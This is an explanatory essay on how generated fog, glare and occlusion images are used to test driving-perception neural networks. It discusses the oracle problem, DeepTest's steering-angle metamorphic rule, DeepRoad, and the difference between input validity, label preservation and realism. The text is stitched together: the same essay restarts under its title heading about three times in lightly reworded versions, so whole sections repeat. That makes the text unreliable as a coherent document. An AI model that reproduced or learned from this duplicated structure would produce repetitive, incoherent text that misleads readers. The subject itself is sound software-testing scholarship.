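# Validity of generated test images and the correct answer when an object can no longer be seen

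## What makes a generated image a fair test, and who says what the right answer is?

Cars, drones and robots that navigate by camera rely on perception software to identify what an image shows. Image classification assigns a class to the whole image, semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road or sky to every pixel, and object detection draws boxes around individual things such as cars and people. Nearly all of these programs are neural networks, and engineers test them on images that people have already labelled correctly. Labelled photographs of bad weather and bad light are scarce, so testers also use generated images. They make these by using software to add fog, glare, darkness or an obstruction to a labelled photograph, called the seed image, or by rendering a whole scene on a computer.

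Suppose a seed image shows a street with a pedestrian at the far kerb, labelled with a box around her, and a tester adds fog in small steps. After a few steps she is faint but anyone could still point to her, so a detector that misses her has made a mistake. After many steps that part of the image is an even grey and a person looking at it sees nobody, but the label is unchanged. If the detector now returns nothing, the test software records a failure, and it is no longer clear that it should, because the image may not be a fair test any more and the label may not be the right answer.

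### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a given test input, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. The problem is minor for a program that computes square roots, since anyone can check the result by squaring it, but it is severe for driving software. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, point out that a full specification of correct driving would mean "recreating the logic of a human driver". Testers therefore look for substitutes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists explicit safety rules, metamorphic testing (described below) and differential testing. In differential testing, the tester runs several systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This method needs no labels, but it misses errors that all the systems share, such as when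 every detector overlooks the same pedestrian.

Generated images appear to remove the need to label each test image by hand. Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe the usual procedure in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The generator slightly changes a seed whose label is known and keeps the label, assuming it is still correct. In one of their experiments, Tian and colleagues turned 1,000 driving images into 70,000 by applying seven alterations at ten strengths each, and no annotator had to look at any of them.

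Reusing the original image's label as the right answer depends on the change being small. Faint speckle that nobody notices doesn't affect whether the picture shows a pedestrian. But fog, darkness and occlusion remove information from the picture, and testers have good reason to increase them to make a test harder.

### Metamorphic relations and the steering-angle rule

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester alters the input in a known way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with a program that computes sines. A tester may have no idea what the sine of 0.7 is, but knows that sin(−x) = −sin(x) and that sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). The tester can run the program on 0.7 and on −0.7 and compare. In general, if *p* is the correct program, *f* a change to the input and *g* the matching change to the output, the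 relation has the form

$$p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

If a program violates either relation, it has a bug, because both are theorems about sines. Satisfying them does not prove the program correct, since a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies both.

For images, testers most often use the relation that the answer stays the same when the weather changes. This is an assumption about roads, drivers and pictures, and it holds only for some amounts of change.

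The steering-angle rule of Tian and colleagues is the historical example. They tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online education company Udacity. Each network takes images from a forward camera and returns a steering angle. In its simplest form the rule demands that the angle for the altered image equal the angle for the seed image. Since a car can tolerate small differences, so strict a rule would raise many false alarms, and the version they adopted is looser:

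$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the angle recorded as the human label of seed image *i*, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester picks, with a larger λ allowing a larger error. The formula is called a metamorphic relation, but it compares the network's angle for the altered image with the seed's label, not with the network's angle for that particular seed. It therefore reuses the seed's label as the correct answer for the altered image and adds a tolerance.

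The tolerance is wide, and it makes the test easier for less accurate networks. The cars in the data set steer at most 25 degrees either way, and the networks work on angles divided by 25. Their mean squared errors on unaltered images were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. Taken at face value and converted back to degrees, these figures mean that at λ = 5, the setting the paper uses for its main counts, an answer may be off by 12.5 degrees for the most accurate network and by almost 18 for the least accurate. At λ = 10, the least accurate network could be off by the full 25 degrees, so on a straight road no angle it can produce would count as an error.

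Even so, fog produced 4,448 violations at λ = 5, against 741 for rain. (The running text swaps these two numbers, but the counts for the separate networks add up to the figures given here.) One network, Rambo, accounts for 4,112 of the fog violations, while the other two had 201 and 135. If all three were tested on the same images, this is some evidence that the fog mostly left the road legible and that Rambo had a weakness of its own, so the rule is useful in that range.

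Tian and colleagues knew that the rule has limits, since rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle. For simple alterations such as rotation, they counted a violation only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its average on the originals. This filter removes alterations that spoil the picture, but it also removes any that the network handles badly overall, which a tester would want to know about. They did not apply it to weather, on the ground that "Rain and fog effects should produce same outputs as original images." They checked the reported errors by hand and rejected 130 of 6,339 as false alarms, 34 of them in fog. They counted an error as a false alarm if the network's angle was safe after all, so the check does not show whether a person could have steered from the picture.

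Suppose a seed image shows a bend that calls for 10 degrees of steering, and fog is added until the frame is blank. A network that can no longer detect the road and steers straight ahead is off by 10 degrees, within the 12.5-degree tolerance, so it passes. If the bend calls for 20 degrees, the same network fails, as would any human who had only that frame. The result depends on the bend hidden by the fog. The recorded angle is still correct in a sense, because the road still bends, but nobody could work it out from the image.

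One of the three networks, Chauffeur, also uses features from the previous 100 frames, and a system with memory might be right to hold its course briefly after it loses the view. A human driver who runs into thick fog mainly changes speed, but these networks output only a steering angle, so the rule cannot test for the most sensible reaction.

Zhang and colleagues kept the relation used in the earlier work but argued that its images were unrealistic. They said the fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled "smoke", and the rain like a set of lines drawn on top. When a network fails on such an image, they argued, it is unclear whether the network or the test is at fault. They trained a generative network on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, used it to repaint ordinary driving scenes, and required that the steering angle before and after differ by no more than a fixed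 bound. They compared each result with the network's own answer to the original image rather than a human label, so a network that is equally wrong in sunshine and in snow passes.

The complaint about realism is fair, but more realistic images would not make the relation valid, because a lifelike snowstorm hides a road just as well as a crude one, and probably better. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* carefully describes these weather changes as "assumed" to keep the original meaning. When preparing the rain footage, Zhang and colleagues also removed by hand the frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. That is reasonable for training an image generator, but it excludes one of the most common ways a real camera behind a windscreen loses its view.

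### Validity, label preservation and realism

The dispute over fog pictures confuses three separate properties of an image. The first is input validity. Later sections use Riccio and Tonella's definition, in which a valid input is one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is the task's subject matter, so a clear photograph of a car is an invalid input for a program that classifies animals. Ordinary software often rejects invalid inputs itself. For example, a square-root function should raise an exception when given a negative number. A neural network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier shown a car will return the name of an animal. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) restates an older idea of validity, which requires an input to belong to the input domain and be executable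 by the software. For a neural network, the second requirement excludes only inputs of the wrong shape.

Label preservation means that the seed image's label is still correct for the generated image. Realism is how closely the image resembles one that a real camera would take. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity in a footnote, using the example of a digitally altered dog that may look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal.

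An image can have any one of the three without the others:

- **Valid only.** One generator that Riccio and Tonella tested, DeepJanus, redraws photographed house numbers as black-and-white outlines. People can often still read them. Where a redrawn 5 now reads clearly as some other digit, the image is valid, but its old label is wrong and it looks nothing like a photograph.
- **Realistic only.** Suppose that a generator for the animal classifier turns a dog into a flawless photograph of a car. A camera could have taken it, but the label "dog" is false and no label in the set fits.
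- **Label-preserving only.** Another generator, DeepXplore, has a "light" operation that raises or lowers all pixel values together, and it turned some handwritten digits into almost uniform white or black that nobody could recognise. Suppose a trace of the 5 survives as a difference of one or two grey levels. The image is neither valid nor lifelike, yet what it derives from is still a 5, and a computer could recover it.

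The last case counts as label-preserving only if a label is correct whenever it is true of the thing the image derives from. If a person must be able to read the label off the image, no invalid image can preserve its label. Researchers use this second definition when they measure label preservation in practice. Riccio and Tonella calculate it over valid images only. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines it as the share of generated images that human evaluators judge to have kept the original class, and reports the images they marked "unsure" as a separate ambiguity score. The two definitions agree when people can see the object and differ when they cannot. A scene label describes what is in the scene, while a visibility label records whether the image shows enough to recognise the object. A data set that stores only scene labels cannot record that the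 pedestrian is no longer visible.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* does not separate realism from validity. It calls stylised or cartoon-like images "arguably not valid test inputs" even where the object is still identifiable. This is partly right, because a road camera will never record a cartoon, so a failure on one is weak evidence about failures on the road. But the two should be kept separate, because a camera could easily record a street so foggy that a person can't tell what is in it. A tester may have good reason to reject either image, but the reasons and remedies differ.

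Riccio and Tonella define validity as a human judgement, and researchers still measure it by asking people. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) had two assessors answer a yes-or-no question about each generated image.

The definition is harder to apply to detection than to digits. In the fogged street, the near kerb, the parked cars and the road surface may all be clearly visible, so the image as a whole is valid even though nobody can label one region of it. If the fog hides the pedestrian but leaves what looks like an empty pavement, a person may say "nobody there" with complete confidence. The image then counts as valid, but the answer is wrong about the actual street.

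### Throwing the image away or changing the answer

In the simpler case, the fog has left nothing to recognise. The image is then invalid by the definition above, and most users of test generators would discard it. Riccio and Tonella explain that invalid inputs make the assessment of quality unreliable. Images with no right answer add noise to an estimate of how often a classifier errs on images that have one, and they can make a decent network look bad.

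A safety engineer has a different purpose, because a vehicle has to do something even when its cameras meet fog, low sun or an unlit road. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, whose hazard checklist appears below, observe that "robustness" in computer vision mostly means good statistical behaviour on noisy data, while in safety engineering it means handling abnormal situations and inputs safely. The square-root function is a useful model here too. Testing it with a negative number is worthwhile because the input is invalid, and the expected result is an exception. On this view, the blank frame belongs in the test set, with the expected output changed from "pedestrian" to something like "cannot tell".

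## What makes a generated image a fair test, and who says what the right answer is?

Cars, drones and robots that navigate by camera depend on perception software, which takes an image and identifies what it shows. Some programs assign a class to a whole image (image classification), some give every pixel a class such as road or sky (semantic segmentation), and some draw boxes around individual things such as cars and people (object detection). Nearly all of them are neural networks, and engineers test them on images that people have already labelled correctly. Labelled photographs of bad weather and bad light are scarce, so testers also make their own images. They either use software to add fog, glare, darkness or an obstruction to a labelled photograph, called the seed image, or render a whole scene on a computer. Both kinds are called generated images.

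Suppose a seed image shows a street with a pedestrian at the far kerb, labelled with a box around her, and a tester adds fog in small steps. After a few steps she is pale but anyone could still point to her, so a detector that misses her has made a mistake. After many steps that part of the image is an even grey, and a person looking at it sees nobody. The label still has the box, so the test software records a failure if the detector returns nothing. It is unclear whether this should count as a failure, because the image may no longer be a fair test and the box may no longer be the right answer.

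### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a given test input, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for a program that computes square roots, since anyone can check the answer by squaring it. It is severe for driving software, because a full specification of correct driving would mean "recreating the logic of a human driver", as *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) points out. Testers therefore use substitutes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists explicit safety rules, metamorphic testing (explained below) and differential testing, in which the tester runs several systems on the same input and takes disagreement as a sign of a fault. Differential testing needs no labels, but it misses errors that all the systems share, such as when every detector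 overlooks the same pedestrian.

Generated images appear to solve this problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the generator slightly changes a seed with a known label and keeps that label, assuming the change has not affected it. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues turned 1,000 driving images into 70,000 by applying seven alterations at ten strengths each, and no annotator had to label the results.

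Reusing the original image's label depends on the change being small. Noise too faint to notice leaves a pedestrian recognizable. But fog, darkness and occlusion remove information from the image, and a tester who wants a hard test has reason to increase them.

### Metamorphic relations and the steering-angle rule

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester alters the input in a known way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with a program that computes sines. A tester may have no idea what the sine of 0.7 is, but knows that sin(−x) = −sin(x) and that sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). The tester can run the program on 0.7 and on −0.7 and compare. In general, if *p* is the correct program, *f* a change to the input and *g* the matching change to the output, the relation has the form

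$$p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A violation proves that the program has a bug, because the relation is a theorem about sines. A program can satisfy both relations and still be wrong, for example by returning zero for every input.

For weather, the usual relation is that the correct answer stays the same when the weather in the image changes. This is an assumption about roads, drivers and pictures, and it holds only for some amounts of weather.

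The steering-angle rule of Tian and colleagues is the historical example. They tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online education company Udacity. Each network takes images from a forward camera and returns a steering angle. In its simplest form the rule demands that the angle for the altered image equal the angle for the seed image. Since a car can tolerate small differences, so strict a rule would raise many false alarms, and the version they adopted is looser:

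$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for the steering angle in seed image *i*, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester picks. A larger λ allows larger errors. The formula is called a metamorphic relation, but it compares the network's new angle with the seed's label and never uses the network's angle for that particular seed. It therefore amounts to copying the label and adding a tolerance.

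The tolerance is wide, and it is wider for less accurate networks. The cars in the data set steer at most 25 degrees either way, and the networks work on angles divided by 25. Their mean squared errors on unaltered images were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. Taken at face value and converted back to degrees, these figures mean that at λ = 5, the setting behind the paper's main counts, an answer may be off by 12.5 degrees for the most accurate network and by almost 18 for the least accurate. At λ = 10 the least accurate network could be off by the full 25 degrees, so on a straight road no angle it can produce would count as an error.

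Even so, fog produced 4,448 violations at λ = 5, compared with 741 for rain. The paper's running text swaps these two numbers, but the counts for the separate networks add up to the figures given here. One network, Rambo, accounts for 4,112 of the fog violations, while the other two had 201 and 135. If all three saw the same images, this is some evidence that the fog mostly left the road legible and that Rambo had a weakness of its own. The rule is useful for finding such weaknesses when the road is still legible.

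Tian and colleagues knew that the rule has limits. They note that rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle. For simple alterations such as rotation, they counted a violation only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its average error on the originals. This filter discards alterations that spoil the picture, but it also discards any alteration that the network handles badly in general, which a tester would want to know about. They did not apply the filter to weather because, they wrote, "Rain and fog effects should produce same outputs as original images." They checked the 6,339 reported errors by hand and rejected 130 as false alarms, 34 of them in fog. They counted an error as a false alarm if the network's angle was safe after all, so the check did not address whether a person could have steered from the picture.

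Suppose a seed image shows a bend that calls for 10 degrees of steering, and fog is added until the frame is blank. A network that can't see the road and steers straight ahead is off by 10 degrees, which is within the 12.5-degree tolerance, so it passes. If the bend calls for 20 degrees, the same network fails, as would any human who had only that frame to go by. The result depends on a bend hidden by the fog. The recorded angle is still correct for the road, but nobody could work it out from the image.

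One of the three networks, Chauffeur, also uses features from the previous 100 frames, and a system with a memory might be right to hold its course for a moment after the view disappears. A human driver who enters thick fog mainly changes speed, which is the most sensible reaction, but these networks output only a steering angle, so the rule could not detect that reaction even if a network had it.

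Zhang and colleagues kept the relation from the earlier work but criticized its images. They thought the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled "smoke", and the rain like lines drawn on top. When a network fails on such an image, they argued, one cannot easily tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They trained a generative network on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, used it to repaint ordinary driving scenes, and required that the steering angle before and after differ by no more than a fixed bound. They compare against the steering angle the network predicts for the original image, not a human label, so a network that is equally wrong in sunshine and in snow passes.

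The complaint about realism is fair, but better pictures do not fix the relation, because a lifelike snowstorm hides a road just as well as a crude one, and probably better. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes these weather changes only as "assumed" to keep the original meaning. When preparing the rain footage, Zhang and colleagues removed by hand the frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. That is reasonable for training an image generator, but it excludes one of the most common ways a real camera behind a windscreen loses its view.

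### Validity, label preservation and realism

The dispute over fog pictures conflates separate properties of an image, one of which is input validity. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is the task's subject matter, so a clear photograph of a car is an invalid input for a program that classifies animals. Ordinary software often rejects invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function should raise an exception when given a negative number. A neural network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier shown a car will return the name of an animal. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) restates the general notion of validity in software testing, which requires an input to belong to the input domain and be executable by the software. For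 a neural network, the second requirement doesn't exclude any input of the right shape.

Label preservation means that the seed image's label is still correct for the generated image. Realism is how closely the image resembles one that a real camera would take. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity in a footnote, using the example of a digitally altered dog that may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

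An image can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. DeepJanus, one of the generators that Riccio and Tonella tested, redraws photographed house numbers as black-and-white shapes that people can often still read. When a redrawn 5 clearly reads as another digit, the image is valid, but its original label is wrong and it looks nothing like a photograph. If a generator turned the animal classifier's dog into a flawless photograph of a car, the image would be realistic, but the label "dog" would be wrong and no other label in the set would fit.

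Images that preserve only their label are awkward to judge. Another generator, DeepXplore, has a "light" operation that raises or lowers all pixel values together, and it turned some seed images into almost uniform white or black that nobody could recognise. If a trace of a handwritten 5 survived in such an image as a difference of one or two grey levels, the image would be neither valid nor lifelike, but it would still derive from a 5, and a computer could recover the digit.

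Whether this image has kept its label depends on what makes a label correct. If the label only has to be true of the original object, the image has kept it. If a person must be able to read the label off the image, no invalid image can preserve its label. Researchers measure label preservation in this second way. Riccio and Tonella calculate it over valid images only. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines it as the share of generated images that human evaluators judge to have kept the original class, and reports the share on which they answered "unsure" as a separate ambiguity score. The two readings differ only when people cannot see the object. A scene label records what is really there, whether or not the image shows it. A visibility label records whether the image shows enough of the object for someone to recognise it. A data set that stores only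 scene labels cannot record that the pedestrian is no longer visible.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* treats realism as part of validity, holding that stylised or cartoon-like images are "arguably not valid test inputs" even when the object is still identifiable. This view has some merit, because a road camera will hardly ever encounter a cartoon, and a failure on one is weak evidence about failures on the road. But realism and validity need to be kept separate to deal with fog. Although a cartoon is unrealistic, a person can still label it, whereas nobody can label a street completely hidden by fog, even though a road camera could easily record one.

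Riccio and Tonella define validity as a human judgement, and researchers still measure it by asking people. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors answered a yes-or-no question about the generated images.

The definition of validity is harder to apply to object detection than to digits. In the fogged street, the near kerb, parked cars and road surface may all be clearly visible, so the image as a whole is valid even though nobody can label one region of it. Partial fog can also mislead people. If it hides the pedestrian but leaves what looks like an empty pavement, a person may say with complete confidence that nobody is there. The image then counts as valid even though the person's answer is wrong.

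### Throwing the image away or changing the answer

In the simpler case, the fog has left nothing to recognise. The image is then invalid, and a tester who wants to measure accuracy has good reason to discard it because, as Riccio and Tonella say, invalid inputs make an assessment of quality unreliable. Unanswerable images only add noise to a measure of how often a classifier errs on questions that have an answer, and they can make a decent network look bad.

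A safety engineer has a different purpose, because a vehicle has to do something even when its camera meets fog, low sun or an unlit road. In *CV-HAZOP*, a hazard checklist for computer vision, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues observe that "robustness" is mostly a statistical notion in computer vision, while in safety engineering it means handling abnormal situations and inputs safely. Likewise, a tester gives a square-root function a negative number to check that it raises an exception. On this view, the blank frame belongs in the test set, with the expected output changed from "pedestrian" to something like "cannot tell".

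The checklist regularly calls for such frames. It applies hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that the chemical industry was using by about 1980. Analysts divide a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm could follow. Zendel and colleagues treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects, and passes through the camera's optics and electronics to the algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost along the way.

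The guide words can lead to images in which an object cannot be seen. The gloss for "no" is "No information can be derived", and its example is a surface that reflects no light. The example for "in front of / behind" is one object that completely occludes another. The parameters of the medium include its transparency and the particles in it, so "less" transparency or "more" particles in effect means more fog, and the method sets no limit on how much.

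An entry in the checklist gives a meaning, its consequences and the resulting hazard. For the camera's exposure, for example, "less" means a shorter exposure time than expected; the consequence is that the sensor captures less light, and the hazard is that underexposure spoils details the algorithm needs. Zendel and colleagues say that if a data set contains no example of a hazard, the entry serves as an informal specification for a new test case. The checklist has no column for the correct output, although the same paper describes validation as comparing an algorithm's output with the expected result. The tester therefore has to find the expected result separately.

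Sources differ on how long the checklist is. Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, giving 884 combinations, and ended with 947 entries because one combination can have several meanings. That total is reliable for the original list, since the counts from sorting it for one application (289 relevant entries, 552 not applicable, 106 undecidable) add up to 947. In an article for the magazine ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger give the total as "over 900" and describe the list as the work of nine experts over a year. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, a 2022 paper that uses the checklist to decide which image alterations matter for safety, gives a total of 1,470 entries, of which it keeps 954.

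## What makes a generated image a fair test, and who says what the right answer is?

Cars, drones and robots that navigate by camera depend on perception software, which takes an image and returns what it shows. Image classification assigns a class to the whole image, semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road or sky to every pixel, and object detection draws boxes around individual things such as cars and people. Nearly all of these programs are neural networks, and engineers test them on images that people have already labelled with the correct answers. Labelled photographs of bad weather and bad light are scarce, so testers also use generated images. They make these either by using software to add fog, glare, darkness or an obstruction to a labelled photograph, called the seed image, or by rendering a whole scene on a computer.

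Suppose the seed image shows a street with a pedestrian at the far kerb, and its label is a box around her. A tester adds fog in small steps. After a few steps she is pale but still easy to see, and a detector that misses her has made a mistake. After many steps that part of the image is an even grey and a person can no longer see her, but the label is unchanged. If the detector now returns nothing, the test software records a failure, even though the image may no longer be a fair test and the box may no longer be the right answer.

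### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a given test input, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for some programs, such as one that computes square roots, because anyone can check the output by squaring it. It is severe for driving software. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest* that a full specification of correct driving would mean "recreating the logic of a human driver". Testers therefore look for substitutes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists explicit safety rules, metamorphic testing (explained below) and differential testing, in which the tester runs several systems on the same input and takes disagreement as a sign of a fault. Differential testing needs no labels, but it misses faults that all the systems share, such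 as failing to detect the same pedestrian.

Generated images appear to avoid this problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the generator starts from a seed with a known label, changes it a little, and keeps the label, assuming the change has not affected it. In one of their experiments, Tian and colleagues turned 1,000 driving images into 70,000 by applying seven alterations at ten strengths each, and no annotator had to label the results.

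The original label can be assumed correct only if the change to the image is small. Noise too faint to notice doesn't change whether the image shows a pedestrian. But fog, darkness and occlusion remove information from the image, and a tester who wants a hard test has good reason to increase them.

### Metamorphic relations and the steering-angle rule

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester alters the input in a known way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with a program that computes sines. A tester may have no idea what the sine of 0.7 is, but knows that sin(−x) = −sin(x) and that sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). The tester can run the program on 0.7 and on −0.7 and compare. In general, if *p* is the correct program, *f* a change to the input and *g* the matching change to the output, the relation has the form

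$$p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A violation proves that the program has a bug, because the relation is a theorem about sines. An incorrect program can still pass. For example, a program that returns zero for every input satisfies both relations.

The usual relation for weather is that changing it leaves the correct answer the same. This is an assumption about roads, drivers and pictures, and it holds only for some amounts of weather.

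The steering-angle rule of Tian and colleagues is the historical example. They tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online education company Udacity. Each network takes images from a forward camera and returns a steering angle. In its simplest form the rule demands that the angle for the altered image equal the angle for the seed image. Since a car can tolerate small differences, so strict a rule would raise many false alarms, and the version they adopted is looser:

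$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for the steering angle in seed image *i*, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester picks, with a larger λ allowing a larger error. The formula compares the network's angle for the altered image with the seed's label, so it amounts to copying the label and adding a tolerance. It is called a metamorphic relation, but it doesn't use the network's angle for that particular seed.

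The tolerance is wide. The cars in the data set steer at most 25 degrees either way, and the networks use angles divided by 25. Their mean squared errors on unaltered images were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. Taken at face value and converted back to degrees, these figures allow the most accurate network to be off by 12.5 degrees, and the least accurate by almost 18, at λ = 5, the setting used for the paper's main counts. A worse network therefore gets an easier test. At λ = 10 the least accurate network could be off by the full 25 degrees, so on a straight road no angle it can produce would count as an error.

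Even so, fog produced 4,448 violations at λ = 5, against 741 for rain. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but the counts for the separate networks add up to the figures given here.) One network, Rambo, accounts for 4,112 of the fog violations, and the other two account for 201 and 135. If all three saw the same images, this is some evidence that the fog mostly left the road legible and that Rambo had a weakness of its own, so the rule is useful in that range.

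Tian and colleagues note that the rule has limits, since rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle. For simple alterations such as rotation, they therefore counted a violation only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its average error on the originals. This filter removes alterations that spoil the picture, but it also removes any that the network consistently handles badly, which a tester would want to know about. They did not apply the filter to weather, reasoning that "Rain and fog effects should produce same outputs as original images." They checked the 6,339 reported errors by hand and rejected 130 as false alarms, 34 of them in fog. But they counted an error as a false alarm when the network's angle was safe, so the check did not address whether a person could have steered from the picture.

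Suppose a seed image shows a bend that calls for 10 degrees of steering, and fog is added until the frame is blank. A network that steers straight ahead because it can't see the road is off by 10 degrees, which is within the 12.5-degree tolerance, so it passes. If the bend calls for 20 degrees, the same network fails, as would any human who had only that frame to go by. The result therefore depends on a road that the image no longer shows. The recorded angle is still correct for the road, but nobody could work it out from the image.

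One of the three networks, Chauffeur, also uses features from the previous 100 frames, and a system with memory might be right to hold its course for a moment after the view disappears. A human driver who suddenly meets dense fog mainly changes speed, but these networks output only a steering angle, so the rule could not detect that reaction, which is the most sensible one.

Zhang and colleagues kept the relation from the earlier work but criticized its images. They argue that its fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled "smoke" and its rain like lines drawn on top, so when a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They trained a generative network on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, used it to repaint ordinary driving scenes, and required that the tested network's steering angles for the original and repainted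 scenes differ by no more than a fixed bound. They compare against the tested network's own answer to the original image rather than a human label, so a network that is equally wrong in sunshine and in snow passes.

The complaint about realism is fair, but more realistic images would not fix the relation, because a lifelike snowstorm hides a road just as well as a crude one, and probably better. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes these weather changes only as "assumed" to keep the original meaning. Zhang and colleagues also removed by hand the frames of rain footage in which wipers crossed the windscreen. This is reasonable when training an image generator, but it excludes one of the most common ways a real camera behind a windscreen loses its view.

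### Validity, label preservation and realism

The dispute over fog pictures conflates properties that an image can have independently of each other. One is input validity. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is the task's subject matter, so a clear photograph of a car is an invalid input for a program that classifies animals. Ordinary software often rejects invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function given a negative number should raise an exception. A neural network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier shown a car will return the name of an animal. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) restates the general software-testing notion of validity, which requires an input to belong to the input domain and be executable by the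 software. The second condition doesn't help identify invalid images for a neural network, because it can execute any input of the right size.

Label preservation means that the seed image's label is still correct for the generated image. Realism is how closely the image resembles one a real camera would take. In a footnote, Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity with the example of a digitally altered dog, which may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

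An image can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. DeepJanus, one of the generators that Riccio and Tonella tested, redraws photographed house numbers as black-and-white shapes that people can often still read. If a redrawn 5 clearly reads as another digit, the image is valid, but its old label is wrong and it looks nothing like a photograph. If a generator turned the animal classifier's dog into a flawless photograph of a car, the image would be realistic, but the label "dog" would be wrong and no other label in the set would fit.

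An image that preserves its label but is neither valid nor lifelike is hard to judge. Another generator, DeepXplore, has a "light" operation that raises or lowers all pixel values together, and it turned some seed images so uniformly white or black that nobody could recognise them. If a trace of a handwritten 5 survived in such an image as a difference of one or two grey levels, the image would still derive from a 5, and a computer could recover the digit.

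This image has kept its label if a label only has to be true of the original object. If a person must be able to read the label off the image, no invalid image can keep its label. Researchers use this second definition in practice. Riccio and Tonella calculate label preservation over valid images only. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines it as the share of generated images that human evaluators judge to have kept the original class, and reports the share they marked "unsure" as a separate ambiguity score. The two definitions give different answers only when people cannot see the object. A scene label records what is really there, whether or not the image shows it, and a visibility label records whether the image shows enough of the object for someone to recognise it. A data set that stores only scene labels cannot record that the pedestrian is no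 longer visible.

Some work treats realism as part of validity. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes stylised or cartoon-like images as "arguably not valid test inputs" even when the object is still identifiable. A road camera will hardly ever meet a cartoon, so a failure on one is weak evidence about failures on the road. But a person can still label the cartoon, and fog makes it necessary to separate realism from validity, because a fogged-out street is a fairly ordinary view for a road camera even though nobody can label it.

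Riccio and Tonella define validity as a matter of human judgement, and researchers still measure it by asking people. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), for example, two assessors answered a yes-or-no question about the generated images.

The definition of validity is harder to apply to detection than to digits. In the fogged street, the near kerb, the parked cars and the road surface may all be clearly visible, so the image as a whole is valid even though nobody can label one region of it. Partial fog may also hide the pedestrian but leave what looks like an empty pavement, and a person may then be certain that nobody is there. The image counts as valid, but that answer is wrong about the street.

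### Throwing the image away or changing the answer

In the simpler case, the fog has left nothing to recognise. The image is then invalid, and a tester who wants to measure accuracy has good reason to discard it. Riccio and Tonella argue that invalid inputs make an assessment of quality unreliable. Unanswerable images only add noise to a measure of how often a classifier errs on answerable ones, and they can make a decent network look bad.

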